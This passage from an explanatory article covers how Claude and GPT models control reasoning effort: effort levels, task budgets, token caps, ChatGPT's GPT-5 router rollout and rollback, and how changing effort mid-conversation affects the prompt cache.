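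The model adjusts how much it reasons for each request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model using tools typically does most of its reasoning right after the user's message and may do none when it only has to process a tool's result. Reasoning per request also tends to shrink as a conversation gets longer. Developers can encourage more reasoning with a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding." Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce its reasoning.

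It is less clear how well the models make this choice. On the spatial puzzles described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly varied its reasoning length with difficulty. But those puzzles were all of the same general kind, and adaptive thinking may be better at distinguishing a factual question from a long calculation.

### What an effort level changes

Current Claude models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At low effort, the model keeps reasoning to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks. At high effort, it reasons on most requests that would benefit. At max, the length of its reasoning is unconstrained.

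At lower effort levels, the model also makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one call, and acts without explaining its plan first. A low setting can therefore reduce the work done as well as the reasoning. Anthropic warns that, in long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when effort is low. Anthropic says effort affects all output tokens but barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's final replies, so developers who want shorter replies should ask for them in the prompt.

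An effort level is a signal that the model has learned to follow through training like that described earlier. It does not fix or cap the number of tokens generated. A model at low effort will still reason about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at high effort. The same setting can therefore produce a short response to one request and a very long one to the next.

Only max_tokens stops generation at a fixed point. Because reasoning and the answer share this cap, long reasoning can leave too few tokens for the answer. When this happens, Anthropic suggests raising the cap if the question needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if it didn't. The developer therefore has to judge how difficult the cut-off requests were, but can do so after seeing them.

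The cap also applies to each request separately. An agent that makes 50 requests for one job, each capped at 16,000 tokens, could use 800,000 output tokens without exceeding any cap.

### Task budgets and the countdown

A task budget covers a Claude model's entire response to one user message, including reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final reply. The model receives a running count of the tokens left, much like the reminders in BudgetThinker. It can use this count to set priorities and finish with a report instead of stopping halfway through an action.

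In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the user asks for a security check of a software project, with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The model makes three requests.

| Request | New tool results | Tokens the model writes | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The job uses 19,000 tokens of the budget, 15,000 written by the model and 4,000 returned by tools. The developer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, which adds up to about 20,820 input tokens, but the budget counts each piece of text only once. The budget is therefore a better measure of new work than of the bill, which also includes resent input.

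The task budget is advisory. A model may exceed it if stopping would be more disruptive than finishing the current action, so Anthropic recommends setting max_tokens as well. The two settings are independent because the task budget covers the whole job and max_tokens covers a single request. Effort is a separate setting that controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step, while the task budget limits how much work it does in total.

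Anthropic advises developers to choose a budget by running a representative sample of tasks without one, adding up the tokens for each task, and starting from the 99th percentile. Only about one task in a hundred in the sample used more than that, so the first budget should have little effect on most tasks. The developer can then lower it and check whether the results get worse. The smallest budget allowed is 20,000 tokens.

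Basing a budget on measured usage avoids relying on the model's own estimates, which were far too low in TRIAGE. But a budget set from a group of past tasks may be far more than an easy task needs and too little for an unusually hard one, and the model still has to divide the tokens among the steps. Any overthinking in the sampled tasks also inflates the measurements.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe it as a single system that switched automatically and combined the best of the company's earlier models. A router sent each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The system was meant to replace a menu of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a "very confusing mess". Paying users could still select the reasoning model.

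Users began complaining about GPT-5's router within days. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users resented the lack of control, and that OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. The technology news site The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to send costly requests to cheaper models. These complaints are weak evidence about how well the router judged difficulty, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o at the same time and many people were upset about losing it.

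On August 12, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users and let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes for GPT-5. OpenAI expected most users to want Auto, which still used the router.

Shortly after GPT-5 launched, Altman said that its router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder reported these figures in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Few people had therefore been choosing reasoning for themselves, but the figures don't measure how many of the extra reasoned answers were better.

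On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote in the release notes that it made the change "to maximize choice".

The Decoder summarised other reasons reported by Wired. An unnamed source told Wired that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told Wired that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. The Decoder also cited the cost of sending more questions to expensive models, but this seems to be its own interpretation.

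None of these reasons implies that the router misjudged difficulty. It could have correctly judged that a question needed several minutes of reasoning and still annoyed a user who wanted an immediate answer. In Zellinger and Thomson's terms, the charge for waiting may have been higher for many free users than the router allowed for. OpenAI also added an "Answer now" button that lets users cut the reasoning short manually, as budget forcing does automatically.

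Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a settings menu as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking". In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for how much thought goes into a response, and promised free and Go users a Think button. On September 14, it retired the auto-switch option for Plus and Pro without giving a reason. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes.

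If free users behave as they did before the router, few of them will press that button, and some hard questions will get too little reasoning. The fast models may partly compensate. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as using "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions, so the model was already making some of the router's decisions while the router was still in use.

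### Controls on GPT-6 and open models

OpenAI lists seven effort values for developers: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model accepts only some of them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", which turns reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept it either. OpenAI's strongest models therefore have no setting that turns reasoning off, and neither do Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The default effort is medium for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

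As with Claude, the effort level doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at every level. Developers can also choose between a standard mode and a pro mode, in which the model does more work on the same request and OpenAI bills for all of it. Mode and effort are set separately, so a request can combine pro mode with medium effort.

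The hard cap is set with max_output_tokens. If a response reaches it, OpenAI marks the response as incomplete. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models, then adjusting that figure based on how many tokens the prompts need.

The *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, a table on the programmer Simon Willison's website, illustrates how uneven the effort levels can be. It covers one short prompt for a drawing in SVG, an image format written as code. GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 output tokens at low effort and 12,638 at max, and the cost rose from 9.6 cents to 63.2 cents. More than half of that increase came between xhigh and max. GPT-5.6 Terra used almost the same number of tokens at low, medium and high, then nearly four times as many at xhigh. GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly more at medium (3,511) than at high (3,454). Much of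 this could be chance, since the table has only one response per setting. The token totals also include the code for the drawing.

Open-weight models such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek's have similar effort settings. The main difference is that whoever runs an open model also controls the software around it, and can add methods such as budget forcing, DEER or DyCon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers can choose an effort level and a cap, but they see at most a summary of the reasoning and can't apply those methods themselves.

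### Changed levels, changed defaults and lost caches

The same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and it changed the levels again for Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 follows low and medium effort more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, so a setting that worked well on Opus 4.6 can produce shallow reasoning on Opus 4.7. Vaibhav Srivastav of OpenAI cautions that the levels of GPT-5.6 Sol don't match those of GPT-5.5, in The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits*.

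Anthropic therefore advises developers to test every effort level on their own tasks when they change models. OpenAI suggests keeping the current level when moving to GPT-6, if the new model supports it. That is a reasonable starting point, but the old level may no longer be the best one.

Companies also change the default, which affects everyone who never chose a level. Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who changes only the model name gets one level less. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a choice of thinking times in ChatGPT and made Standard the default, after some users complained that answers took too long. The previous default for Plus subscribers was the longer setting, now called Extended.

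Setting a level explicitly protects users from a change in the default, but not from a change in how much reasoning that level provides. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it found that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced Extended by mistake and did not restore it until February 4, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. For those 25 days, users who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before, and any tests of Extended measured a different setting from the one available before and after.

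Changing the effort level during a conversation can also be expensive, because it can stop the service from reusing its stored computations, known as the prompt cache. In Anthropic's demonstration, the second request in a conversation reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third changes the effort from medium to low and reads none, so the service has to process all 3,546 again.

In a long conversation, this can cost more than the lower effort saves. At the GPT-6 Astra prices in Willison's table ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), processing 100,000 tokens of conversation costs $1, as much as writing 20,000 output tokens. The real loss is somewhat smaller because reading from the cache also costs money, but reducing effort for one routine question would rarely save that many tokens.

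Both companies now offer a way around this. Several recent Claude models accept a new effort level attached to a single message, and GPT-6 models accept an update placed between responses. Both methods leave the earlier text unchanged, so the cache still works. This makes it practical for an application to match effort to difficulty at each turn, but the developer still has to decide which turns are hard.
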